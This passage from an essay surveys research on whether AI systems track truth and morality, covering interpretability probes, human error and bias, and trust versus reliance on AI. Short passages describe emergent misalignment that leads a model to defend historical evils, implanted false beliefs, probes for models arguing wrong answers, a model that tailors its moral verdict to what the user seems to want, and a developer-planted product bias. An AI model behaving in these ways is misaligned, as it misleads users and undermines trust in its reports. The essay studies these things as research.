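The researchers tried eight probes from earlier work, and each failed at least one of the three tests. Their own probe passed all three. They trained it on elementary facts and on answers that conflict with an instruction, so the obedience test was closer to its training data than the other two were. The results show that a high score on ordinary true and false sentences is weak evidence that a probe has found truth, and that a linear probe with better training data can separate truth from the three alternatives tested.

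Role-play makes it harder to tell whether a model tracks truth, because the model can write as someone who is wrong. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play characters such as Charles Darwin and used probes to score false claims from the character's time, such as that an invisible aether carries light waves. On their scale, the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Training Llama 3.3 70B on 300 examples of a character's answers made it speak convincingly in character but raised its scores for the old errors by only 0.05. They also tested emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material makes a model behave badly more widely. This training raised the scores of falsehoods about historical evils by 0.28, and the model more often defended them when challenged.

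The small rise suggests that playing Darwin hardly changes what a model represents as true. But the old errors scored 0.43 after the rise, so they must have scored about 0.38 before it, well above the average falsehood. This is possibly because the probe partly tracks how often people have asserted something. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be tracking likelihood or coherence.

von Klinski and colleagues tested role-play with statements that the models had produced themselves, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues put theirs in the user's message. They collected 8,916 responses from three models, some in the voice of characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Many older probes failed to pick out the falsehoods, particularly when the researchers placed the true and false answers after the same instruction to play the character. A probe that works on a list of facts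 may therefore fail on a model's own lies.

Even a probe that passes all these tests may be following what the model accepts rather than what is true. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers implanted false facts in models, using methods that included training on documents that treated the facts as true. On standard probes, the implanted claims then looked more like true statements than false ones. A misinformed person's beliefs would behave the same way, so this result supports the idea that models have something like beliefs. It also means a probe can't be expected to reveal an error the model has fully absorbed. The persona tests don't address this, because von Klinski and colleagues left out questions the model got wrong in its ordinary role as an assistant.

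*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that probes usually sort every statement into true or false, although a model may have no information about the city in a statement, and proposes that they also allow "neither". The seller's claim about this particular car belongs in that third group. To help the buyer, a model would have to weigh the mismatched paint against the seller's word, and recalling where cities are is little evidence that it can do so.

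### Whether models can tell when they are wrong

In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues introduced a simple way to get a model to assess an answer, using a score they called P(True). A researcher asks the model whether the answer is (A) correct or (B) incorrect, then divides the probability the model gives to A by the combined probability of A and B. If A gets 0.6 and B gets 0.2, P(True) is 0.75.

Cho and colleagues found that P(True) and their probes were about equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones on ordinary questions. On popular misconceptions, the probes did far better, and P(True) was close to chance. Semantic entropy also did worse than the probes there. This method measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when it answers the same question several times. It would catch the three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai, but not a misconception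 that a model repeats every time.

So a small model can contain a usable signal that an answer is wrong and still endorse the answer when asked. This counts against Quattrociocchi and colleagues' claim that a model has no inner signal of its own uncertainty. It is also a problem for the defenders, because their case depends on that signal guiding what the model says.

There is some evidence that models use the correctness signal. When Cho and colleagues pushed Qwen2-7B's activations along the correctness direction, its hallucination rate changed by 9.1 percentage points. When they removed the signal, detection fell to chance. The removal is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it shows that the probe needed the signal, not that the model does.

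Other work suggests that researchers can read such a signal in many places. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) asked models to argue for right and wrong answers and trained probes to tell the arguments apart. The best probes were more than 90% accurate, although those on the smallest models did no better than guessing. After removing the direction a probe had used, the researchers could often find another that worked, and in some models they found nearly 100. They doubt that the arguments for wrong answers are true deception, since they had told the models to make them. The models also don't necessarily use every direction that a probe can read. Cho and colleagues, who studied correctness, could trace the causal effect to at most five dimensions.

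None of these scores measures calibration, and *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* warns that existing probes don't give reliable estimates of a model's confidence. Cho and colleagues also studied much smaller and older models than the leading ones of late 2026. Outsiders can't run the same test on a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra, because they can't read its activations. A chatbot's "I'm 90% sure" is useful to the buyer only if someone has checked how often that chatbot is right when it says this.

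### Moral concepts inside models

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) used much the same method to look for moral concepts in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that groups moral concerns under care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. To find a direction for fairness, they ran moral scenarios through a model, averaged its activations for the scenarios about fairness, and subtracted its average for the rest.

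They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern, without showing the models the labels. The models separated the concerns in ways that matched the human labels. They already had this structure after pretraining, and post-training changed parts of it. Adding one of the directions to a model's activations while it was answering shifted its moral answers in the expected way.

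These results make it hard to argue that models use moral words without any internal organisation. But a model could tell fairness from loyalty without being able to tell fair from unfair. The study also compared moral wrongs with breaches of convention, which comes closer to moral judgement because it requires distinguishing cheating someone from merely behaving oddly. That distinction still isn't enough to decide which side is right when a promise conflicts with a buyer's interests.

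A model may also represent a concept without using it to reach a verdict. When asked about the deposit, a model might activate its fairness direction because the question mentions promises and money, and then choose the verdict that the buyer seems to want. The fairness direction would help it write a persuasive paragraph about fairness but would have played no part in the decision. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models adapted their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. Their own steering experiment shows that researchers can change a model's answer by manipulating a direction, but it doesn't show how much that direction affects answers without intervention.

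Cappelen and Dever are cautious about such findings for a different reason. Researchers see what activates part of a network, describe it in their own words, and may then assume that the model uses the same concept. Cappelen and Dever argue that finding an internal representation is neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a model has a particular mental state.

The Othello experiment suggests a better test. Researchers could edit a model's internal record of one morally relevant fact, such as whether the seller knew about the crash, and see whether the verdict changed as it should. Editing an irrelevant fact, such as the seller's name, should make no difference. They could also remove the fairness direction and see whether the model got worse at deciding cases about fairness while its other answers stayed the same.

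Developers already depend on models to apply values in cases that no rule covers. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency, and dropped much of the detailed guidance on style. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), explains the change by saying that more capable models need judgement when instructions don't settle what to do. OpenAI is also exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter, hoping that the reasons will affect what the models do.

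## The case that people are no more reliable

Both sides so far have compared AI with a person who weighs the evidence and knows why she reached her verdict, a standard that real people often don't meet. The parity argument is that AI's errors don't disqualify it as a judge, because people make similar errors. It has three versions of different strength, and each needs different evidence.

### Three strengths of the parity argument

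The weakest version has two premises:

1. People often make mistakes about what is true, who is honest and what is right.
2. These mistakes do not disqualify people as judges.

If both are true, mistakes alone can't disqualify AI either. A few well-documented human errors are enough to support this version. It is a reply to someone who reads ChatGPT's invented story about John Major and the pond and concludes that a chatbot can't judge anything, but not to Quattrociocchi and colleagues, whose objection doesn't depend on mistakes.

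The middle version adds a claim about numbers:

3. On a particular task, AI makes mistakes about as often as people do.

If people are no more reliable than AI on a task, error rates give no reason to accept a person's answers and reject AI's. To show that people are no more reliable, researchers have to give people and AI the same cases with the same information, score both against the ground truth, and count false alarms and misses separately. The result holds only for the task they tested, since an AI system that matches people at spotting false headlines may not match them at spotting lies.

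The strongest version replaces the third premise with two others:

4. On a particular task, AI makes fewer mistakes than people do.
5. Nothing else about the choice between them matters more than the number of mistakes.

Preferring the person on that task would then itself be a mistake. A test of accuracy can support the fourth premise but not the fifth, which requires showing that AI's mistakes do no more harm than people's and that it doesn't matter much whether a person has to answer for the decision. People who make the strong argument often leave the fifth premise unstated.

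### Reasons that people make up

Critics of AI judgment say that a language model produces plausible words where a person would weigh evidence. Those who think people are no more reliable answer that people, too, often reach a conclusion by a process they can't observe and then give a plausible reason for it.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason for their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected them when the researchers suggested it.

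In another of their experiments, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. He was warm in one version and cold in the other. Most students who saw the cold version found his accent irritating and said it had made them like him less. But the accent was essentially the same in both versions, so their dislike of him probably made it irritating. A car buyer who dislikes a seller could make the same mistake and sincerely believe it is because his story sounds false.

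Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their choices by working out what would plausibly cause them, not by remembering how they decided. If so, someone who wasn't there should be able to give equally good explanations. To test this, Nisbett and Bellows asked women to rate a job applicant from her file. They varied five facts in the file, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, and asked the women how each fact had affected their ratings. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such facts would affect the ratings. For intelligence, the women's reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the real effects (1 is a perfect match and 0 is none), and the outsiders' guesses had a correlation of 0.98. For likeability, the women's reports had a correlation of −0.31 with the real effects, but they still closely matched the outsiders' guesses.

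These results are less conclusive than they look. Each correlation compares group averages for just five facts. A later reanalysis of the same data found clear evidence that the participants had access to their own reasoning. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledge that they mostly chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied that position affected their choice to avoid looking foolish.

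In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) caught people giving reasons for their choices that couldn't be true. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face that the participant had just rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% even when interviews afterwards were counted. Some explained their choice by a feature that only the rejected face had. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the others.

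The researchers call this effect choice blindness. The false explanations are examples of confabulation, in which a person makes up an account without meaning to deceive anyone. According to a report on the website of The Psychologist, Johansson said that interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that people had noticed the swaps and were too embarrassed to mention them. The effect isn't limited to photographs of strangers, which people may not care much about. When Hall and colleagues (2010) secretly switched samples that people had just tasted or smelled, participants noticed no more than half of the swaps, even between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. In 2012 Hall, Johansson and Strandberg reversed some of the moral statements that 160 people had just rated on a questionnaire, and 69% accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view.

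There is also good evidence that introspection can be accurate. Some participants who received the wrong photograph gave a reason that fitted the face they had really chosen, such as a smile that the woman in that photograph didn't have. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), a much larger set of studies, found that people often know quite well how they made a choice. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed in nine ways, such as size and nearby traffic for the homes. They then reported how much each attribute had mattered, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. The participants were also more accurate than observers who had seen all their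 choices and could earn money for good guesses, which is hard to explain if people only apply general theories to themselves.

Morris and colleagues listed the nine attributes, so participants knew what they were supposed to weigh, whereas the shoppers had no reason to suspect that position mattered. People may therefore be good at reporting the considerations they deliberately weighed but poor at noticing influences that would never occur to them. For example, the buyer could probably tell a friend how much the mismatched paint counted in her decision, but not how much the seller's accent did.

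This evidence weakens one contrast between people and models, because people's stated reasons, like models', are an unreliable record of how they reached a verdict. But it has little to do with grounding. The shoppers were wrong about why they preferred one pair, but they were looking at real stockings and would have noticed if a pair had been torn.

A better reason to think that human judgement is less grounded than critics assume is that people get most of their beliefs from other people's words. Hardly anyone who knows that smoking causes cancer has examined the evidence. Their belief depends on a chain of testimony, much as Cappelen and Dever argue that a model's does. But people can sometimes check a claim for themselves. The buyer can go and look at the door, while a chatbot with no camera or search tool has only her description of it.

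### How much professionals disagree

People who argue that humans are no more reliable than AI also point to professionals, because volunteers in an experiment have little practice at the task and nothing to lose. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein collect evidence that trained people often give very different answers to the same case, an unwanted variation they call noise. In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman uses the example of judges, who ought to give the same sentence in the same case.

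According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem*, in 2015 Kahneman presented a series of cases to 48 of a large insurance company's underwriters, the specialists who set premiums. The cases were realistic and routine. In an interview reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), he explains that disagreement is measured as the difference between two randomly chosen underwriters' premiums, divided by the average of the two. For example, premiums of $8,000 and $14,000 differ by $6,000, or about 55% of their $11,000 average.

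strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* reports a median difference of 55% between underwriters and 43% between claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out. Asked how much variation they would expect between experts, 828 senior executives from various industries gave a median answer of 10%.

An audit of this kind doesn't require a ground truth. Whatever the right premium is, two underwriters who are $6,000 apart can't both be within $2,900 of it. But the audit also can't show how far wrong they are on average, because they might all charge too much. If bias means the average error, and noise means the standard deviation of the judgements around their own average, then

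mean squared error = bias² + noise².

Software that always charged half the right premium would have no noise, but it could bankrupt an insurance company. Language models are not free of noise either, since slightly rewording a question can change their answers.

Judges can disagree widely about how to sentence the same defendant. In *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974), about 50 federal judges in the north-eastern United States read the same reports on convicted defendants and decided on sentences. Twenty of the reports came from real cases, with names and other identifying details changed. In the first case, the sentences ranged from 3 years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the defendant should go to prison at all. Leaving out the most extreme sentences reduced the disagreement only a little.

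Almost every judge was relatively severe in some cases and relatively lenient in others, so the differences weren't due to a few unusually harsh or lenient judges. More experienced judges disagreed just as much. In practice, the parole board would have reduced some of the differences. In the first case, the prisoner could have applied for parole after about 1 to 6⅔ years, depending on the judge.

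For *Sentence Decisionmaking* (1981), Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues interviewed 264 federal judges across the country and gave each 16 hypothetical cases. The book *Noise* draws on this survey. According to Next Big Idea Club's summary of the book, the average sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by an average of three and a half years. The judges had only seven facts per case, so they may have filled in the gaps differently. Clancy and colleagues accept that more information might have reduced the disagreement, but they cite earlier research in which people who decide sentences and parole relied on no more than about five factors.

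For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts over about two decades from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. The experts typically gave a probability to each of three possible outcomes, such as a country's economic growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same. Tetlock then compared the forecasts with what happened and scored the experts' calibration and discrimination. Specialists did hardly better than experts from other fields, and simple statistical rules that extrapolated from the past did better than both groups.

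The questions were difficult, and many were about events several years away, so the experts' answers show little about their judgement on matters that are easier to check. In later forecasting tournaments, which began in 2011, Tetlock and his colleagues found that some volunteers were consistently good at shorter-range questions, and that training, teamwork and averaging made forecasts more accurate. The first study is therefore good evidence against relying on a confident individual expert, but weaker evidence against people's judgement in general.

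A more famous finding, that judges grant parole less often when they are hungry, is much less secure. In 2011 Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso reported on 1,112 rulings by Israeli judges, most of them on parole. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session, almost none by the end, and about 65% again after a break to eat. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard pointed out that the order of the cases wasn't random. Prisoners without lawyers tended to come up last before a break, and they succeeded only 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with lawyers. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they took legal representation into account. Glöckner later showed by simulation that judges could produce much of the decline by putting off long cases until after a break, because favourable rulings take longer. Since cases weren't randomly assigned to times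 of day, the study can't settle whether hunger was the cause. The sentencing experiments are better evidence of human inconsistency, because every judge received the same reports.

### Whether people hold AI to a double standard

If human judgement is this inconsistent and this hard to see into, it may be unfair to demand more from software. Yet in three experiments, Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) found that people required more transparency from algorithms than from human decision-makers. The researchers suspect this is because people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide (Young, 2022).

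Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that this double standard is hard to justify. A judge gives reasons for a sentence, but nobody can inspect how her brain weighed them, and some of the real influences may be unknown to her. The law still accepts her reasons as good enough, and higher courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible. They conclude that software should explain its decisions in the same everyday terms, without anyone having to trace its internal calculations. An insurer's system could tell a driver that she would have paid less if she had driven less at night. In their view, the standard should depend on how much is at stake, not on whether a person or a machine decides. They accept that a stricter standard for AI would probably be justified if AI became much more accurate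 and less discriminatory than people.

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reply that an explanation in everyday terms sometimes leaves out what matters most. Their example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor sent the aircraft's automatic stability system a false reading, and the system pushed the nose down. In everyday terms, the system "believed" that the nose was too high, but anyone trying to prevent another crash needs to know that the design depended on a single sensor. Engineers can inspect and change such a design much more easily than a brain, so Günther and Kasirzadeh hold that people bear more responsibility for what algorithms do and should demand more of them. They add that some systems may have no everyday explanation. A network that recognises dogs, for example, might rely on a combination of pixel values that people have no word for.

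Another reply is that transparency matters less when people already know roughly what to expect. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that AI may be as transparent as people are, but argues that it is still reasonable to demand more transparency from AI. The hidden processes in human decisions are similar from person to person, and people have lived with them for a very long time. AI systems differ from one another, change quickly and may fail in unfamiliar ways, including new kinds of discrimination that are harder to detect. Hill says this is not a double standard, because he would be equally wary of a new kind of human whose hidden processes were as unpredictable.

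The sentencing studies make Hill's claim about uniformity look too strong, since a defendant could get 3 years or 20 depending on the judge. But his argument can still hold, because people have measured that range and designed institutions to narrow it. Günther and Kasirzadeh's point seems to me harder to answer.

Our inability to inspect a judge's mind is no reason to avoid inspecting an AI system if engineers can find dangerous flaws that way.

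### Which people to compare AI with

Only a test of a chatbot can support the middle or strong version of the parity argument, because it may judge badly even if people do too. If two federal judges would give the same man 3 years and 20 years, at least one of them is wrong, but a chatbot's answer of 11 years could also be wrong.

The result of such a test also depends on which people the researchers choose. The volunteers who rated Italian news sites for Loru and colleagues had no training in assessing sources, and a professional fact-checker would probably have done better. Most important decisions involve more than one person. Averaging the independent judgements of four underwriters would halve the noise, because noise falls with the square root of the number of judges. Any bias they share would remain.

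Rules can also help. The United States introduced federal sentencing guidelines in 1987, and Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback found that they significantly reduced the differences between judges with comparable caseloads. The guidelines have been advisory since the Supreme Court's Booker decision in 2005, as Federal Defender's *USSC Report on Racial Disparity Is Flawed and Being Misused* (2018) explains. The studies from the 1970s are poor evidence of how much judges disagree now, because the judges they describe had no such guidelines to consult.

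An invented example shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a disability benefit and 500 are entitled to it. Caseworkers wrongly refuse 100 people, of whom 60 appeal, and a tribunal corrects 50 of those refusals. The tribunal also awards the benefit to 10 people who aren't entitled to it.

| Who decides | Wrongly refused | Wrongly paid | Correct out of 1,000 |
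| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained volunteers | 150 | 150 | 700 |
| Caseworkers, no appeals | 100 | 60 | 840 |
| AI system, no appeals | 80 | 70 | 850 |
| Caseworkers, with appeals | 50 | 70 | 880 |
| AI system, with appeals | 40 | 80 | 880 |

The AI system is far better than the volunteers and slightly better than the caseworkers. But an agency that replaced its caseworkers and tribunal with the AI system alone would make 30 more mistakes, and 30 more people would go without money they were entitled to. If it replaced only the caseworkers, and the same proportion of people appealed and won, it would make the same number of mistakes as before.

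That last comparison assumes that people appeal as readily against software as against caseworkers. If the system's letters gave no usable reasons and only half as many of the wrongly refused people appealed, the tribunal would correct 20 refusals instead of 40, and the total would fall to 860. A caseworker's stated reason can help with an appeal even if it doesn't fully explain the refusal. If the stated reason is that the claimant can walk 200 metres, the claimant can ask her doctor to confirm that she can't.

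## The case for relying on AI without trusting it

The benefits agency could decide whether to use the AI system without first settling whether the system judges anything. It would need to know how often the system wrongly refuses people, keep the tribunal to correct some of those refusals, and take responsibility for the rest. Some philosophers think people should treat all AI this way, relying on it where its record is good and keeping their trust for other people.

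### What trust adds to reliance

To rely on something is to act on the assumption that it will do what you need. Annette Baier (1986), in *Trust and Antitrust*, distinguishes this from trust with the example of Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who could tell the time by the philosopher's regular habits. If Kant had overslept one day, they might have felt disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because betrayal is possible only when someone has counted on another person's goodwill. As a first approximation, Baier defines trust as accepting that someone could harm you out of ill will, while not expecting them to.

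People can therefore keep relying on someone they no longer trust. If someone has poisoned food in the local shop, its customers may still have to shop there. They can rely on poisoners' fear of the security guards and on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits. They trust the shopkeeper only if they also count on him to care whether his food harms them.

Later philosophers have disagreed about what trust adds to reliance. Durán and Pozzi (2025) use the example of a doctor in their survey of the debate, *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*. A patient relies on her to make the right diagnosis because she has the training. If he also trusts her, then depending on the account, he expects her to want him to get well (goodwill), to honour her duty to act in his interest (commitment), or to answer for any harm she does (responsibility). If she prescribed a drug because its manufacturer paid her to,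 he could rightly feel betrayed even if the drug worked.

Goodwill alone doesn't seem to be enough. Richard Holton's counterexample is a confidence trickster, who relies on his victim's goodwill but doesn't trust her.

### Why Ryan thinks AI cannot be trusted

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) objects to European Union guidelines that describe AI itself as something people should trust. Ryan accepts that a person can have confidence in an AI system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to its mistakes. He then considers three kinds of account of trust.

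On affective accounts of trust, such as Baier's, the trusted party must care about the person relying on them. Ryan argues that a developer can program an AI system to imitate care, but that the system feels nothing and its decisions don't matter to it. On normative accounts, the trusted party ought to do what they are trusted to do, and others can blame them if they don't. Ryan argues that AI doesn't meet this condition either, because nobody can hold an AI system responsible.

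Rational accounts of trust require only a prediction, usually based on past behaviour, that the other party will do what is expected. AI can meet this condition, but Ryan says this amounts to reliance, not trust. His example is a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal penalties. Staff who know this can predict that he will treat them well, but they don't trust him. If he stopped, he would disappoint them but not betray them.

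The argument from responsibility is the stronger of Ryan's two. He largely asserts that AI systems feel nothing, and he was writing about systems built for limited tasks. But a chatbot is hard to blame whether or not it feels anything. Ryan also thinks that calling AI trustworthy does practical harm, because it helps companies shift responsibility onto their products.

### Wider meanings of trust

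Many people say they trust Google Maps or don't trust their phone's battery. *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (Viehoff, 2023) discusses several philosophers who take such remarks literally. C. Thi Nguyen holds that to trust something is to rely on it without asking whether it will fail, so a climber can trust a rope. Philip Nickel holds that a doctor trusts a diagnostic system when she gives it discretion over something important and expects it to do its job, and that she blames its designers if it fails.

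Ferrario (2026), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, treats trust as a measure of how people rely on a system. Other things being equal, the less effort someone puts into monitoring the system, the more they trust it. He imagines a lung specialist, Bob, who uses an AI system to look for COVID-19 in X-rays. Like his colleagues, Bob follows the system when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. But he also keeps rereading its documentation, interrupting other doctors for second opinions and inspecting its technical details. Bob relies on the system as appropriately as his colleagues do but trusts it less.

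Durán and Pozzi question an earlier version of this idea, in which reliance becomes trust once people stop monitoring what they rely on. People rely on many things without monitoring them, so it isn't clear why stopping should turn reliance into trust. Ferrario's newer account avoids this problem by dropping the threshold, so that all reliance involves some trust, but this implies that people trust their light bulbs.

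Much of this dispute is about what "trust" means. Viehoff argues that if everyone shared one concept of trust and knew what they meant by it, it wouldn't matter which concept they chose. A doctor who says she trusts a system and one who says she merely relies on it may check the same results and hold the same company responsible, in which case they have no practical disagreement.

People don't share one concept of trust, and which one they use can affect what they do. A patient who hears that he can trust a hospital's AI might conclude that he needn't check its advice, or that it has his interests at heart. Viehoff has the opposite worry, that if only people can be trusted, then only people can be distrusted, and users lose a natural way to object to a machine. This seems less serious, because users can still call the machine unreliable and distrust the company that made it.

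How much users trust a system also matters. In an experiment with dermatologists, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that those who trusted the system more made better use of its correct advice but were worse at keeping to their own correct answers when its advice was wrong. Encouraging users to trust a system more may therefore replace one kind of mistake with another. It is more useful for them to know which cases the system gets wrong.

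### How a record can justify belief

Computational reliabilism is the view that a computer's record can justify believing its results even when nobody can follow how it reached them. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, developed it for computer simulations, which involve far more steps than any person could check. They started from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a good espresso machine. A good cup makes the next one more likely to be good if it came from a reliable machine, but not if a bad machine produced it by luck.

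In Goldman's theory, the process only has to be reliable, and nobody has to know that it is. Durán and Formanek add that scientists need reasons to think so, and list four sources of them:

- **Verification and validation.** Programmers check that the software solves its equations correctly, and scientists compare the results with measurements.
- **Robustness.** Researchers see whether differently built models agree. Two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy closely agreed on when it would peak, although one had 5 to 10% more of the population falling ill.
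- **History.** Techniques build up a record of successes and failures.
- **Expert knowledge.** Experts know which assumptions and results are plausible. Durán and Formanek consider this weak evidence by itself.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the view to machine learning and warns against relying on accuracy alone. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people by their faces. According to Durán, it was right about 95% of the time. He argues that this accuracy gave nobody a reason to believe that a particular person was a criminal, because crime depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network used only facial features.

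Even if the figure were correct, it would not mean that the network could reliably identify criminals in the general population. About 1,120 of the photographs showed people without convictions, and the rest, roughly 40%, showed people who were wanted by the police or had been convicted. If the network made mistakes about 5% of each group, more than nine in ten of the people it labelled criminals would have been wanted or convicted. But in a town of 10,000 people with 100 criminals, it would correctly label 95 of the criminals and wrongly label 495 innocent people, so fewer than one in six of the people it labelled criminals would be criminals.

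A useful record therefore has to describe the cases as well as the score. It should identify the exact version of the model, the task, how the testers established the ground truth, and how many cases they used. The number of cases matters because a system that is wrong 3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting a hundred answers right in a row (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). The record should also report false alarms and misses separately. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) adds results for different groups of people, tests under real conditions of use, rules for when not to use the system, notice of updates and a statement of who is responsible.

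They also argue that when a person makes the final decision with AI's help, the record should cover the two together. A review they cite of more than 100 studies found that, on average, such pairs did no better than whichever of the two was better alone. An agency therefore can't assume that adding a caseworker to an accurate system will make its decisions more accurate.

An AI's track record can stop applying when the task changes. Durán gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments with some success in the United States, although reports suggest that IBM exaggerated that success. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to what local doctors thought best. Some of the mismatch may reflect different medical practice rather than error, but a hospital in Seoul still couldn't rely on the American results.

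A new version of the model raises the same problem, even if the task hasn't changed. The old results are some evidence about the new version, but it may do better overall and worse on the cases a particular user cares about. The user needs to test it again, ideally on the old cases as well as new ones. Computational reliabilism allows for occasional errors, but if they persist, Durán says, the system no longer counts as reliable.

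### Whether the record makes judgement irrelevant

People can rely on AI in this way without deciding whether it makes judgments. Quattrociocchi and colleagues think language models have no beliefs, and Cappelen and Dever think they do, but both sides could read the same test results and agree on whether to use a model for a task. They could rely on it as sailors rely on a printed tide table, without considering whether it understands anything.

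A good test record justifies relying on a model only for cases like the ones in the test. Suppose a model rates news outlets accurately because unreliable ones often write about the "deep state". It would fail if those outlets adopted a calmer style, while a model that assessed their sourcing might keep working. How a system reaches its answers is therefore evidence about where it will stay accurate. Someone who relies on a system without considering how it reaches its answers has to stay close to the tested cases or keep testing.

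Knowing a system's error rate on a task is also not enough by itself. Durán and Pozzi imagine a generally reliable medical system that tells one patient with cancer that he is healthy. The system's overall record may hardly change, but he could die. A second test might catch the mistake, and if nothing does, somebody has to be held responsible. Kerasidou and colleagues argue in *Before and beyond trust* that healthcare should aim for reliance backed by strong laws and regulation rather than trust, because trust can leave patients vulnerable.

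The car buyer doesn't know how often a chatbot is wrong about whether a seller like hers is honest. But she can check whether the car has been in a crash by having a mechanic inspect it, and the mechanic can be held responsible for the report.

### Users who cannot check

Many people ask a chatbot because they can't work out the answer themselves. Ferrario argues similarly that people using any kind of AI usually have no correct answer to compare its output with when they make a decision, and that if they had one, they wouldn't need the AI. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice about mixing two medicines without looking it up is vulnerable to its mistakes and may not stop to question it. By Nguyen's definition she trusts it, even if she says she doesn't.

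A defender can answer that airline passengers don't inspect the engines either. Their reliance is reasonable because other people do the inspecting and can lose their jobs if they do it badly. But passengers then have to count on the inspectors, which looks a lot like trust. Moving the trust from the machine to people who can be held responsible is an improvement, but it doesn't help with the many everyday questions for which nobody has tested the chatbot. A user who can't check the answers to those questions has little basis for relying on them, whether or not she calls it trust.

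Relying on a model also means depending on its developer, as Ryan accepts. In his example, eBay users rely on the auction site's software but trust the company and its employees. Sanchez, Russo and Conover (2025) similarly argue that trustworthiness belongs to a network in which people play a fundamental role, not to the machine alone.

Users might try merely relying on the developer as well, as Baier's customers rely on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits. Fear of lawsuits and lost sales gives a developer good reason to fix faults that customers notice, but it protects them much less against faults they can't see. If a developer trained its chatbot to favour one manufacturer's cars, a car buyer who used it might never find out. Independent testing could reveal the bias, but without it she has to trust the developer to some extent.

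Holding the developer responsible is not always simple because, as Durán and Pozzi point out, engineers can't always foresee what a system that learns will do. Ryan replies that a carmaker should still answer for a crash caused by its self-driving software. This seems right for compensation, since a company can pay for harm its product causes even if nobody foresaw the particular fault.

### Moral advice without an agreed record

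Computational reliabilism is hardest to apply to moral advice. A process is reliable if it usually gives true or otherwise adequate results, so measuring its reliability requires knowing which results are true or adequate. Questions such as whether it is fair to back out of a sale have no agreed answer to score against. Researchers could count how often a chatbot agrees with most people, or with a panel of ethicists, but that would measure only agreement, and the majority could be wrong.

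Durán describes a related difficulty with the concept of health. Programmers can define it by normal biological measurements, and the software will apply that definition to everyone. But some communities consider blood transfusions harmful and would regard anyone who had received one as unhealthy. Even if the software scored well against the programmers' definition, that wouldn't show that those communities were mistaken, and the meanings of "fair" and "right" are at least as disputed.

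A chatbot can still have a track record on parts of a moral answer. Testers can measure how often it gets the facts or the law wrong, how often it overlooks someone the decision would harm, and whether changing only the names changes its verdict. A chatbot that did well on all of these could still give the wrong verdict. The buyer would have good reason to use it to find considerations she had missed, such as what the seller would lose if she backed out. She could weigh those herself, but she would have no comparable reason to accept a conclusion just because the chatbot had reached it.

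## How often AI and people get facts right

Testers can look up the answers to most factual questions, so they can build a record of accuracy, which moral advice lacks. In tests published in 2026, chatbots scored between 19% and 96%. Much of that spread comes from differences in the questions and how testers marked the answers.

### Questions about the day's news

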